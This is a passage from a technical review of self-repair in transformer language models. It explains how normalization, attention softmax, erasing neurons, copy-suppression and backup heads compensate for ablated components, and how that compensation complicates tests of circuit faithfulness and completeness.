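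They describe this as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise figure, because the averages were too extreme to interpret without the limits. Limiting the values raises the average by hiding cases where normalization lowered the logit, and lowers it by hiding cases of overshooting. An average of 30% could mean that normalization restored the full direct effect on 3 tokens out of 10 and none of it on the other 7.

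The 30% is also a share of the head's direct effect, although the paper sometimes presents it as a share of self-repair. For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 and self-repair of 0.3, 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, which is half of the self-repair.

Later work suggests that the share due to normalization depends on the kind of edit and on which components are examined. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 small while holding the normalization scales at their clean-run values. The backup heads retained about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, so rescaling can't be the main source of that growth. The average growth among the other heads fell below zero, so rescaling had made many of them look more responsive than they were. Ahmad and colleagues could attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they studied to normalization, but they swapped in values from an opposite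 prompt, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream's norm as deletion does.

### How attention weights make up for each other

The softmax inside an attention head can also hide the effect of removing an attention score. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If an edit removes the first position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the head's output remains 1. The output changes only if the edit removes both positions' scores.

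The same thing happens with less extreme weights. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 on the same values, the output is 0.9. Removing either of the first two scores lowers it to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The two separate losses add up to about 0.16, but removing both scores together lowers the output by 0.9.

The same thing happens with very small edits. Let $a_j$ be the score of position $j$, $s_j$ its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ the rate at which the model's output $z$ changes with that weight. Then

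$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If every position with a noticeable weight contributes equally, $g_j - g_k$ is zero wherever $s_k$ is noticeable, so the derivative is close to zero. A method that ranks components by gradients would then give a low rank to the components that directed the head's attention to those positions.

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They took the most important 1% of attention weights and kept those where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal contributions. Every input contained such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together had a bigger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. The counts depend on the thresholds, but the mechanism follows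 from attention weights summing to one.

A head's softmax can compensate for changes to the head's inputs. It can't compensate if a researcher overwrites the head's whole output, though a later head's softmax can. For example, an early component may mark one mention of a name for later heads to attend to. If an ablation removes the mark, a later head may attend to another mention of the same name instead.

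### Neurons that stop erasing

Normalization and the softmax don't account for the anti-erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in late MLP layers. Rushing and Nanda illustrate anti-erasure with an early component that adds 1 to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Without the early component, the later one subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The later component has therefore repaired 0.7 logits of the direct effect.

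The later component compensates only if its output depends on the earlier one. If some third component had caused both the +1 and the −0.7, removing the earlier component would leave the −0.7 in place, and the logit would fall by the full 1.

To find out which neurons in an MLP layer compensate for an ablated attention head, Rushing and Nanda ablated L10H11 in Pythia-160M and measured every neuron in the last MLP layer. For each of the 2% of tokens where that layer compensated most, they picked the neuron whose direct effect rose most. These neurons usually had a negative direct effect before the ablation and a less negative one after it. The layer as a whole almost always raised the correct logit on the same tokens, so measuring only its total effect would have missed this weakening of negative effects.

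When Rushing and Nanda ablated L30H8 in Llama-7B, a handful of the top neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for nearly all of that layer's repair. Each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the selected tokens, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

That sum is easy to misread because other neurons change in the opposite direction. If the top five neurons restore 0.5 and hundreds of others together take away 0.2, the layer's total repair is 0.3, and the top five appear to account for more than all of it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer hardly respond, while the rest make small changes that largely cancel but whose absolute values add up to a non-negligible amount. In Llama-7B, typically only the top neuron was an erasing one.

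The neurons that compensate also differ between prompts. The same neurons often compensated throughout a prompt, but in the Pythia-160M experiment no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Different neurons may suppress different groups of words. If so, a list of repairing neurons from one set of prompts would poorly predict which neurons repair in another.

Rushing and Nanda's method of selecting neurons probably exaggerates the pattern. Among thousands of noisy values, those that rise most tend to have started unusually low, even if no neuron is an eraser. Ahmad and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing candidate neurons from the weights before making any edit, and in four newer models they still found neurons that oppose an earlier neuron and oppose it less when its signal weakens.

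The cancellation between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found in intact models works in a similar way. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's opposition to it changed roughly in proportion. Such a layer will also oppose less when an ablation removes part of the previous layer's output.

### How copy suppression relaxes

Attention heads can also erase. The best-understood case is L10H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. McDougall and colleagues found that on ordinary web text it mainly performs copy suppression, lowering the logit of a word that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text.

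Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", because words that have appeared once are likely to appear again. L10H7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The same behavior hurts performance in the IOI task, because the right answer, "Mary", has already appeared.

The head's weights support this account. For 85% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 96%, predicting the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other token. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions.

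L10H7 attends less to "Mary" when the prediction of "Mary" is weaker. Ablating the name movers, which predict "Mary", weakens that prediction, so L10H7 lowers the name's logit less. The other negative head, L11H10, responds the same way, and together the two heads account for the 39% of the repair mentioned earlier.

Copy suppression can only repair predictions of words that already appear in the text. It couldn't have restored "baseball" in the Chinchilla experiments, for example, because the prompt about Honus Wagner doesn't contain that word.

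Backup heads also push "Mary" up after the ablation, but their attention changes in the opposite direction:

| Type of head | When name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the name movers are gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit | Lowers it less |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit | Raises it more |

McDougall and colleagues tested which part of the name movers' output controls these changes. Most backup heads responded much the same when the change in their queries excluded the direction that raises the logit of "Mary". They must be responding to some other part of the name movers' output, which the experiments didn't identify. Even the negative heads depended only partly on the "Mary" direction.

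Copy suppression can also repair itself. Once L10H7 has lowered a word's logit, L11H10 has a weaker prediction to suppress. When the researchers hid L10H7's output from all later components but still let it reach the logits, the two heads suppressed the same words twice. The model's loss rose about twice as much as when L11H10 still received the output. So after a complete ablation of L10H7, L11H10 will often take over some of its suppression.

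*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests these suppressing heads on a task where copying gives the wrong answer. Replacing the suppressing head's output lowered the preference for the right answer by 2.66 logits in a 160-million-parameter model, 1.76 in a 410-million-parameter model and 1.59 in a 1-billion-parameter model. All three still chose correctly more often than chance. Early in training, when suppression was weak, the smallest model preferred the wrong answer by 0.75 logits. Giving that early model the head's fully trained parameters made it prefer the right answer by 0.85 logits. These heads are clearly useful in an intact model, so their repair after an ablation could be a by-product.

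### Side effects and active responses

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but changed their minds when they found that normalization plays a role in it. The final normalization scale can change without any later head or neuron computing anything different. The shift in attention weights is also an arithmetic side effect, since removing one score automatically increases the other weights.

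Anti-erasure, copy suppression and backup heads are active in the sense that a later component's output changes because its input has changed. Freezing that output at its clean value therefore prevents the repair, as Gong and colleagues showed for the backup heads. After they removed the name movers, the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and freezing the backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups' response grew as they removed more name movers. This doesn't mean that the model detects damage, because a component can follow the same rule in the clean and ablated runs and still produce different outputs.

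Normalization is hard to separate cleanly from active compensation, because some neurons work by changing the normalization scale. Baroni and colleagues studied three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 medium, which affect all logits about equally and so have little direct influence on which token ranks highest. Ablating them increased the original model's loss but had no effect in a copy of the model with a constant scale. If such neurons changed their activity after an ablation, Rushing and Nanda's method would count most of the resulting effect as normalization, even though the neurons had responded actively.

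### Which heads seem to go unrepaired

Rushing and Nanda informally observe that later layers don't seem to make up for the loss of previous-token heads or induction heads. They also doubt that a model could easily duplicate S-inhibition heads, which work as part of a longer chain. They suggest that some tasks are so basic that fixed heads handle them, while others are too complex to repeat in several layers. These heads are exceptions to Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a running estimate of the answer.

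Part of the difference may come from the measure, which counts only the repair of direct effects. A previous-token head mainly supplies information to later heads. If another head supplied the same information after the first was ablated, the model would have repaired the first head's main function. This repair might not show up in the measure, because the first head's direct effect could be close to zero both before and after the ablation.

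Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by removing a group of heads, freezing one other head at its clean output, and recording how much further performance fell. They tested name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads, and compared the results with their score for finding backups. The two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, covering all four groups, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. This suggests that the model also partly compensates for losing induction and S-inhibition heads, though the correlation doesn't measure how much of their function it recovers.

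## Is compensation a response to damage, or opposition that was already there?

An ablation compares a component's contribution with an upstream signal present and with it gone. If the contribution is higher with the signal gone, the component may have started compensating only once the signal was lost. Or its output may always have depended on the signal's strength, so that weakening the signal slightly would also have raised the contribution slightly.

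The two readings predict different results when a researcher gradually removes the signal. In the table, the signal's strength falls from 1, its normal value, to 0, where it favours neither answer, and then to −1, where it favours the wrong answer as strongly as it normally favours the right one. The entries show how much each of three made-up components contributes to the right answer.

| Component | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
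| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Line, inactive in the intact model | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Line, opposing in the intact model | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Reducing the strength from 1 to 0 raises all three contributions by 0.4, so an ablation to exactly 0 would show the same compensation in each. The first two components also look equally inactive in the intact model, so only measurements at other strengths, such as 0.5, can distinguish them.

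Ahmad and colleagues made such measurements and conclude that compensation happens when opposition that existed before the ablation weakens, as in the last row.

### Removing a signal by degrees

Their dose scale turns any clamp of an activation into a signal strength. If the activation is $a(x)$ on one prompt and $a(x')$ on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, clamping it to $v$ on the first prompt is a dose of

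$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

The neuron with the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin has $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. On the true statement, clamping it to 5 is therefore a dose of 0.5, clamping it to 4 is a dose of 0, and clamping it to 2 is a dose of −1. Doses between −1 and 1 keep the neuron between two values that it takes on real prompts.

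The task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. The researchers took about 1,200 known facts and made a false version of each by swapping in another answer of the same type. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens.

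The signal they removed came from the neurons they call the core, one in Llama and two in each of the other models. Setting the core to its value from the partner prompt removed 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

The possible compensators were 97 units, chosen by searching the weights for units whose output raises or lowers the logits of words about truth or falsity. Of these, 67 were single MLP neurons, and most of the others were directions in the outputs of attention heads. The core could affect 81 of the units, since the other 16 were in the same layer as the core or an earlier one.

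To measure what a unit contributes at a given dose, they nested one intervention inside another:

1. Run the true statement with the core clamped to the dose, and record the verdict margin.
2. Run the false twin with the core clamped to the same dose on its own scale, and record the unit's activation.
3. Repeat the first run, but overwrite the unit with the activation from the second.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 1.

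They repeated this with the roles of the two statements reversed. A positive result means the unit supports the right verdict in the altered model. In the example, a dose of 0.5 sets the core neuron to 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. At a dose of 0, the neuron is 4 on both, so any difference the unit still shows must reach it by another route. At −1, the neuron's original values on the two statements are swapped.

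### How straight are the responses?

Ahmad and colleagues describe each unit $r$ with a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = o_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $E_r$ is the unit's contribution, $o_r$ is its contribution at a dose of 0, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how strongly it depends on the core. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

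Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the significance threshold. The paper describes the 68 as following the law, but the test for inclusion was only that the slope wasn't zero, which doesn't establish that the responses are linear.

The evidence for that comes from doses left out of the fit. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance at these doses, with a median error of 9% of a unit's range.

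A straight line would have fit a sharp switch much worse. When fitted to the switch in the table at 1, 0 and −1, the line predicts a contribution of about 0.17 at 0.5, where the true value is 0. That error is 42% of the range. So most of these units probably don't switch on suddenly within the tested range.

A gentle curve is harder to rule out. A quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the new doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, and the paper acknowledges that its test doesn't favour a line over other smooth curves. It also reports that adding a quadratic term hardly changed the slopes, but this is little evidence against curvature. The doses are symmetric about zero, so the estimated slope would stay almost the same however strongly the response curved.

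Each line also needed two values of $o_r$, one for true statements and one for false ones, with the same slope for both. With a single value, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each unit's average. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses flattened out, and only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines.

### Opposition that eases

The strongest counterweight in Qwen is a neuron in layer 27 that lowers the logit of "false". In the intact model, it reduces the margin of the right verdict by about 2.9. The reduction is about 1.8 on the fitted line at a dose of 0, and 0.5 when measured at −1. At −3, the neuron instead increases the margin by about 3.

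An ablation at a dose of 0 would therefore record about 1.1 of compensation from this neuron, even though the neuron would still oppose the right answer. Its support for the right answer at negative doses doesn't show that it has taken over the core's function either. At those doses the core favours the wrong answer, so a neuron that opposes the core favours the right one.

Normalization can't produce a change of sign like this, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number. The earlier 4.5% limit on normalization's share of the responses comes from one counterweight in each of three models. In half the cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution the wrong way.

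The responses don't depend on instruction tuning or on one kind of edit. The main counterweights also responded in the base versions of all four models. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a perturbation of many components to reverse the verdict. Fifteen of 31 units began to support the right verdict under the swap, under the trained perturbation, and under both together.

When the core has two neurons, however, swapping both can move the counterweights by more than the sum of the responses to swapping each alone, as it did at low doses in Mistral. Some units supported the right verdict only after both swaps. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the neuron left unswapped in each single swap, which still carries part of the signal.

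### What the weights can predict

If the coupling exists before any ablation, it should be visible in the weights. For each unit, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes with the directions the unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

This score has no sign, so it predicts which units will respond strongly but not whether they will compensate or pass the signal on. It also ranks the units' effects in the intact model about as well as it ranks their slopes. A match in the weights doesn't favour a line over a switch, because a switch would also have to receive the core's signal. The match does support the more basic point that these units were already connected to the core.

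It is unclear how far the result extends. All the measurements in these four models come from one task, at the single token where the model gives its verdict. The researchers also chose units with an obvious connection to truth or falsity, and warn that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to this selection. Units without such a connection might behave differently.

### Every ablation has a dose

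On this scale, an experimenter who performs a standard ablation doesn't choose the dose. The activations on each pair of prompts determine it.

Suppose a mean ablation sets a neuron to 4.5. On a pair of prompts where the neuron's values are 6 and 2, this is a dose of 0.25 for the first prompt, which leaves some of the signal in place. On a pair with values of 5.2 and 4.8, the same ablation is a dose of −2.5 for the first prompt, well past the partner's value. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the two answers are equally common, but Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as large as 5.1 on individual pairs.

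Zero ablation is neutral only if the neuron's two values average to zero. Resample ablation with prompts from the same task has two outcomes, which are about equally likely. A replacement from a prompt with the same answer leaves the dose near 1, so it removes almost nothing, while one from a prompt with the opposite answer reverses the signal. If a counterweight has a slope of −0.4, a same-answer replacement would produce almost no compensation and an opposite-answer replacement would produce about 0.8. Averaging over many replacements gives 0.4, a value that may not occur in any single run.

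This could account for some of the noise that McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda found in their resample ablations, but probably not all of it. Rushing and Nanda worked on general text, where a passage has no partner with the opposite answer and the dose has no clear definition. They also measured heads in the last layer, where rescaling was the only possible source of repair. Ahmad and colleagues present their theory as a single explanation of self-repair, but outside their own task they tested it only on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

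### The law in the IOI circuit

That test used 300 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names exchanged. The core was two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. Ten of the heads studied are in later layers. Seven of these had a negative slope and a nearly linear response, and none of the ten was a relay.

The copy-suppression head L10H7 accounts for most of the coupling. Its slope is −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next steepest head's. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that L10H7 attends less to a name when earlier heads predict that name less strongly.

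The backup heads have much smaller slopes, but these slopes agree with other measurements. L11H2 and L10H2, whose effects changed most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, have slopes of −0.13 and −0.08. L10H1, whose effect hardly changed in that experiment, has a slope close to zero, as does L10H6.

The tenth head, L11H10, was the only one with a clearly curved response. Its contribution first fell and then rose as the dose decreased. Clamping L10H7 along with the name movers made the response almost straight and raised the share of variance explained by a line from 41% to 97%. L11H10 had been receiving much of the name movers' signal through L10H7, so a curved response in one component can come from an intermediate component.

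The count of seven depends on how the researchers chose the value for the second swap. With the method from the true-or-false task, all ten heads had significant slopes, though the predictions at new doses were less accurate. When they left the intact model out of the fit, two of the ten slopes were no longer significant, and the slope of one earlier head that the core can't affect became significant. The steep slope of L10H7 is much better established than the exact number of heads.

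### Layers that partly cancel the layer before

Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, even with nothing removed. On about 100,000 tokens, they computed the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds. In those five families, it averaged about −0.2. If both additions were equally long, the second would cancel a fifth of the first. Additions from layers farther apart were mostly perpendicular or reinforced each other.

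A similarity of −0.2 is large for such long vectors. Random vectors with 4,096 entries, the length used in Llama 3.1 8B, typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. Real layers use some directions more than others, so the researchers also compared layer outputs drawn independently from real text. A typical case of correction was still about three standard deviations from what this comparison predicted.

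To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, they scaled the first layer's contribution to the second layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The cosine similarity became more negative almost linearly as the contribution grew. This isn't quite the same as the linear relationships in Ahmad and colleagues' work, because a cosine also depends on the length of everything else the second layer writes. But it does show a graded response in models with no component removed.

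When Patrawala and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution completely, the similarity often became positive, especially in earlier layers, which means the second layer wrote some of what was missing. If the second layer's opposition had only weakened, the similarity would have risen no higher than zero. In the affine law, these layers have a negative slope, which represents their ongoing opposition, and a positive $o_r$, which represents some support of their own. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts the model in an unnatural state, and that the positive similarity could have a different cause from the ordinary correction.

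They then computed the Jacobian $J$ of the second layer alone. The symmetric part of this matrix gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue $\mu$:

$$\bar J = \tfrac{1}{2}(J + J^{\top}), \qquad \bar J q = \mu q$$

If the first layer adds one unit along $q$, the second layer responds by adding about $\mu$ units, leaving about $1 + \mu$. The second layer cancels the addition completely if the eigenvalue $\mu$ is −1, doesn't respond if it is 0, and adds another half unit if it is 0.5.

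The researchers looked at the fifty directions that contributed most to a first layer's output, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Their eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5, so the second layer cancels some directions and reinforces others rather than weakening them all equally. Suppose a layer writes (2, 2, 1) along three directions with eigenvalues of −1, 0.5 and 0. If the next layer responds linearly, it writes (−2, 1, 0), and the sum is (0, 3, 1). The cosine similarity between the two layers' outputs is about −0.3, even though the second layer completely removed the first component and strengthened the second. In pairs of layers without the correction, most eigenvalues were near 0.

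Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several possible features and the next uses context to remove the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer might remove those that don't fit. To support this, they found more corrections at numbers, dates and punctuation, and about one more correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of earlier text. But they didn't test the account directly, which would require showing that the reversed directions represent ideas that the context rules out.

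The correction can't explain self-repair in general. GPT-2 doesn't show it between whole layers, yet GPT-2 small contains the best-studied backup heads. The correction is also strongest in the first two thirds of a model, while most measured repair of direct effects happens later. The result does make standing opposition more plausible, because opposition is common in undamaged models.

### Can a line look like a switch?

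Some of the best evidence for a switch comes from heads that seem unimportant until others are removed. When Gong and colleagues ablated each head of the intact GPT-2 small separately, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 94% after they removed the name movers.

A component with a linear response can produce the same pattern. A neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has $o_r = 0.095$ and $\gamma_r = -0.093$. In the intact model the two terms nearly cancel, so the neuron contributes only 0.002, but at a dose of 0 it contributes 0.095. Anyone who tested it only before and after an ablation would probably call it dormant, but a straight line explains 90% of the variance in its response.

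Testing a single ablation strength can't show whether compensation starts at a threshold or grows gradually. It gives only two points, the intact model and the ablated one, and a straight line fits any two points. Gong and colleagues found that removing more name mover heads made the backup heads respond more, which suggests a graded response. But removing heads one by one isn't the same as weakening one signal, since different heads may carry different information.

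The word "counterweight" can also mislead here, because it describes the slope, and a unit with a negative slope may still help in the intact model. L10H2, for example, helps a little while the name movers work and more when they are ablated. It already depended on the name movers before the ablation, but that didn't require it to oppose the correct name.

Graded dependence is the better interpretation for most of the units that Ahmad and colleagues measured. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out components in other settings that have almost no connection to the core in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. Finding such a component would require testing intermediate doses on components chosen for their response to ablation, as well as on those chosen from the weights.

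### Why would a model compensate at all?

Under Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis, each layer improves a running guess at the next token. If predicting that token requires copying a name, an early head that can copy it does so and also writes a signal that the name has been copied. Later heads that could copy the name then do less of it. Without the early head, the name still has to be copied and the signal is missing, so a later head copies it.

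If heads' outputs act as "done" signals, later heads would do less when more of the work is already complete, which would produce a negative slope. Rushing and Nanda looked for such signals by adding three times a head's own output to its input. One head in GPT-2 medium, L21H1, then contributed less to the right token. Other heads contributed more in the same test, so not every head's output acts as a "done" signal.

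In another experiment, GPT-2's backup heads received the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began moving names. The backups can therefore do the job from the same input. But this intervention is equivalent to zeroing every component between that point in the residual stream and the backups, so it can't identify what normally holds the backups back. The apparent lack of repair for previous-token and induction heads also counts against iterative inference as a general account of repair.

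McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which might explain backup heads but not erasure. In the earlier example, one component adds 1 to a logit and another, the eraser, subtracts 0.7 in response, so the logit is 0.3 in the intact model and 0 when the first component is ablated. Without the eraser, the intact logit would be 1 and the ablated logit would still be 0. The eraser makes the ablation look less harmful only by lowering the intact score, so it does not protect the model.

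Protection depends on $o_r$, a unit's contribution once the signal is gone. In Ahmad and colleagues' fits, about two thirds of the 52 counterweights have a negative $o_r$, so they still work against the right verdict at a dose of 0. They would help if the core were wrong, because they oppose its signal in either direction. That could reduce the influence of an overconfident component, but it also does some harm whenever the component is right.

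Training checkpoints offer a little evidence about when compensation develops. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent correction between neighbouring layers in OLMo 7B after 5% of its training. The correction was visible by 21% and then grew stronger, so it is unlikely to be a passing effect of unstable training. This timing doesn't show whether failing components caused the correction, since a model could keep a defence it had learned from earlier failures. A direct test would track real component failures during training and check whether backups appeared after them.

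Models may also compensate because they need to cope with damaged text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only models on error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then corrupted some of the numbers and tested whether the models could predict the next one. Their 10-layer model was still correct about half the time when 40% of the positions were corrupted. Training on damaged input is therefore not necessary for recovery.

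Patching clean activations into the corrupted runs showed how the recovery develops. In the first layer, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as patching a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the clean positions had more effect, and in late layers nearly all the effect came from patching the position that makes the prediction. Five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift.

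Removing up to all eight heads in one layer of the same 10-layer model left its accuracy close to normal, averaged over the choice of layer. But tolerance of missing heads and recovery from bad input could have different causes. A few intact numbers near a corrupted one are enough to work out a sequence's rule, so the input contains spare information even if no component has a backup. Garg and Beck treat recovery from bad input as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

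After the researchers fine-tuned the model on sequences with half the positions corrupted, it tolerated more damage, reaching the same 50% accuracy with 90% of positions corrupted. Its accuracy on clean sequences barely changed. They didn't report whether later components also compensated more for an ablated head. Measuring self-repair before and after this fine-tuning would test this directly.

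## What does compensation do to claims about circuits?

Researchers usually test a claimed circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking that the behaviour survives. Compensation weakens this test because a circuit can reproduce the behaviour and still leave out components that the full model would use if part of the circuit failed.

### Faithful but incomplete

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests and applied them to their indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ a circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference with everything outside $C$ mean-ablated. A circuit is faithful if $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$. For the IOI circuit, which has 26 heads, $F(M)$ is 3.56 and $F(C)$ is 0.46 lower, or 87% of $F(M)$.

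A faithful circuit can miss half the mechanism if the model has two redundant paths. Suppose the logit difference is 3 with either path alone or with both. A circuit with only the first path has $F(C) = 3$, the same as the model. But knocking out that path lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0, while the model's stays at 3.

Completeness, the second test, therefore requires the circuit and the model to agree after knockouts too. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness

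$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ is empty, this is just the faithfulness test.

The third test, minimality, excludes components that do nothing. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. Being free to choose $K$ matters for redundant parts. In a circuit with both paths, removing a component from the first path changes nothing while the second path works, but lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0 once the second path is gone. Backup heads can qualify in the same way, with the name movers in $K$. All 26 heads passed, though the bar was low, since the smallest effects were only about 1% of the original logit difference.

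Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit with half as many heads, leaving out the backups and the negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, a closer match than the 26-head circuit's. But when they knocked out random subsets or whole groups of heads, the model did much better than the naive circuit, so the naive circuit failed on completeness. The close match was probably partly a coincidence, because leaving out the negative name movers raises the logit difference and leaving out the backups lowers it.

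The 26-head circuit passed those knockout tests but failed a harder one, in which Wang and colleagues built $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The incompleteness reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the naive circuit did about as badly. The sets that caused the largest gaps usually mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't explain these sets.

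Heimersheim and Nanda describe negative heads as an unsolved problem. A researcher who has found only half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can seem to have recovered all of a model's performance. Measuring KL divergence over the whole output helps, because it penalizes deviations in either direction, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

Measuring probability makes harmful heads easier to miss. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring the negative name mover L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the other heads.

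### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Redundancy also affects the search for a circuit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe connections in a circuit as AND, OR or ADDER gates. Their toy model has two heads, A and B, that feed one MLP. Each head normally outputs 1, except that B outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version. A corrupted head outputs 0. With $x$ as the sum of the two outputs, the MLP computes $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ for an AND gate, $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ for an OR gate and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ for an ADDER gate, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

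| Gate | Both clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Both corrupted | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

As in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, noising misses both inputs to the OR gate and denoising misses both inputs to the AND gate. Either method finds both inputs to an ADDER gate.

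Most automatic circuit searches use noising. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, one of the best known. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing each component's incoming connections one at a time with their corrupted values. If a replacement raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes that connection before trying the next.

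In an OR gate, deleting the first input changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. Deleting the second input then turns the gate off, so ACDC keeps that one. The circuit it returns is faithful but contains only one of the two inputs, and the order of the search determines which.

Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer. A method that ranks components by gradients recovered neither input to the OR gate, and a method that learns which components to keep recovered one input along with several unnecessary components. The gradient method fails because a small change to either input has no effect on the gate's output when both inputs are on.

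In these failures, ACDC leaves connections out, but the ones it finds can still be right. When GPT-2 small was tested on completing a range of years, ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. Conmy and colleagues thought the OR problem had many easy fixes, but they prioritized explaining real language models, where it was less clear which fixes would help.

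### Combining noising and denoising

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose searching with both noising and denoising. For ACDC, they add the change in KL divergence from noising a connection to the change from denoising it, and compare the sum with the threshold. The search then keeps an OR input because of its denoising effect and an AND input because of its noising effect.

Running the two searches separately also sorts the connections by type. Those that only noising finds are AND connections, those that only denoising finds are OR connections, and those that both find are ADDER connections. This works only if the two searches return similar numbers of connections. If the noising search returns many more, ADDER connections are misclassified as AND connections.

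To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small:

- For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one.
- For OR gates, removing one had little effect.
- For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

The results of removing one connection are partly circular as evidence. The researchers had already picked OR connections because noising them had little effect. The results of removing two connections are more informative.

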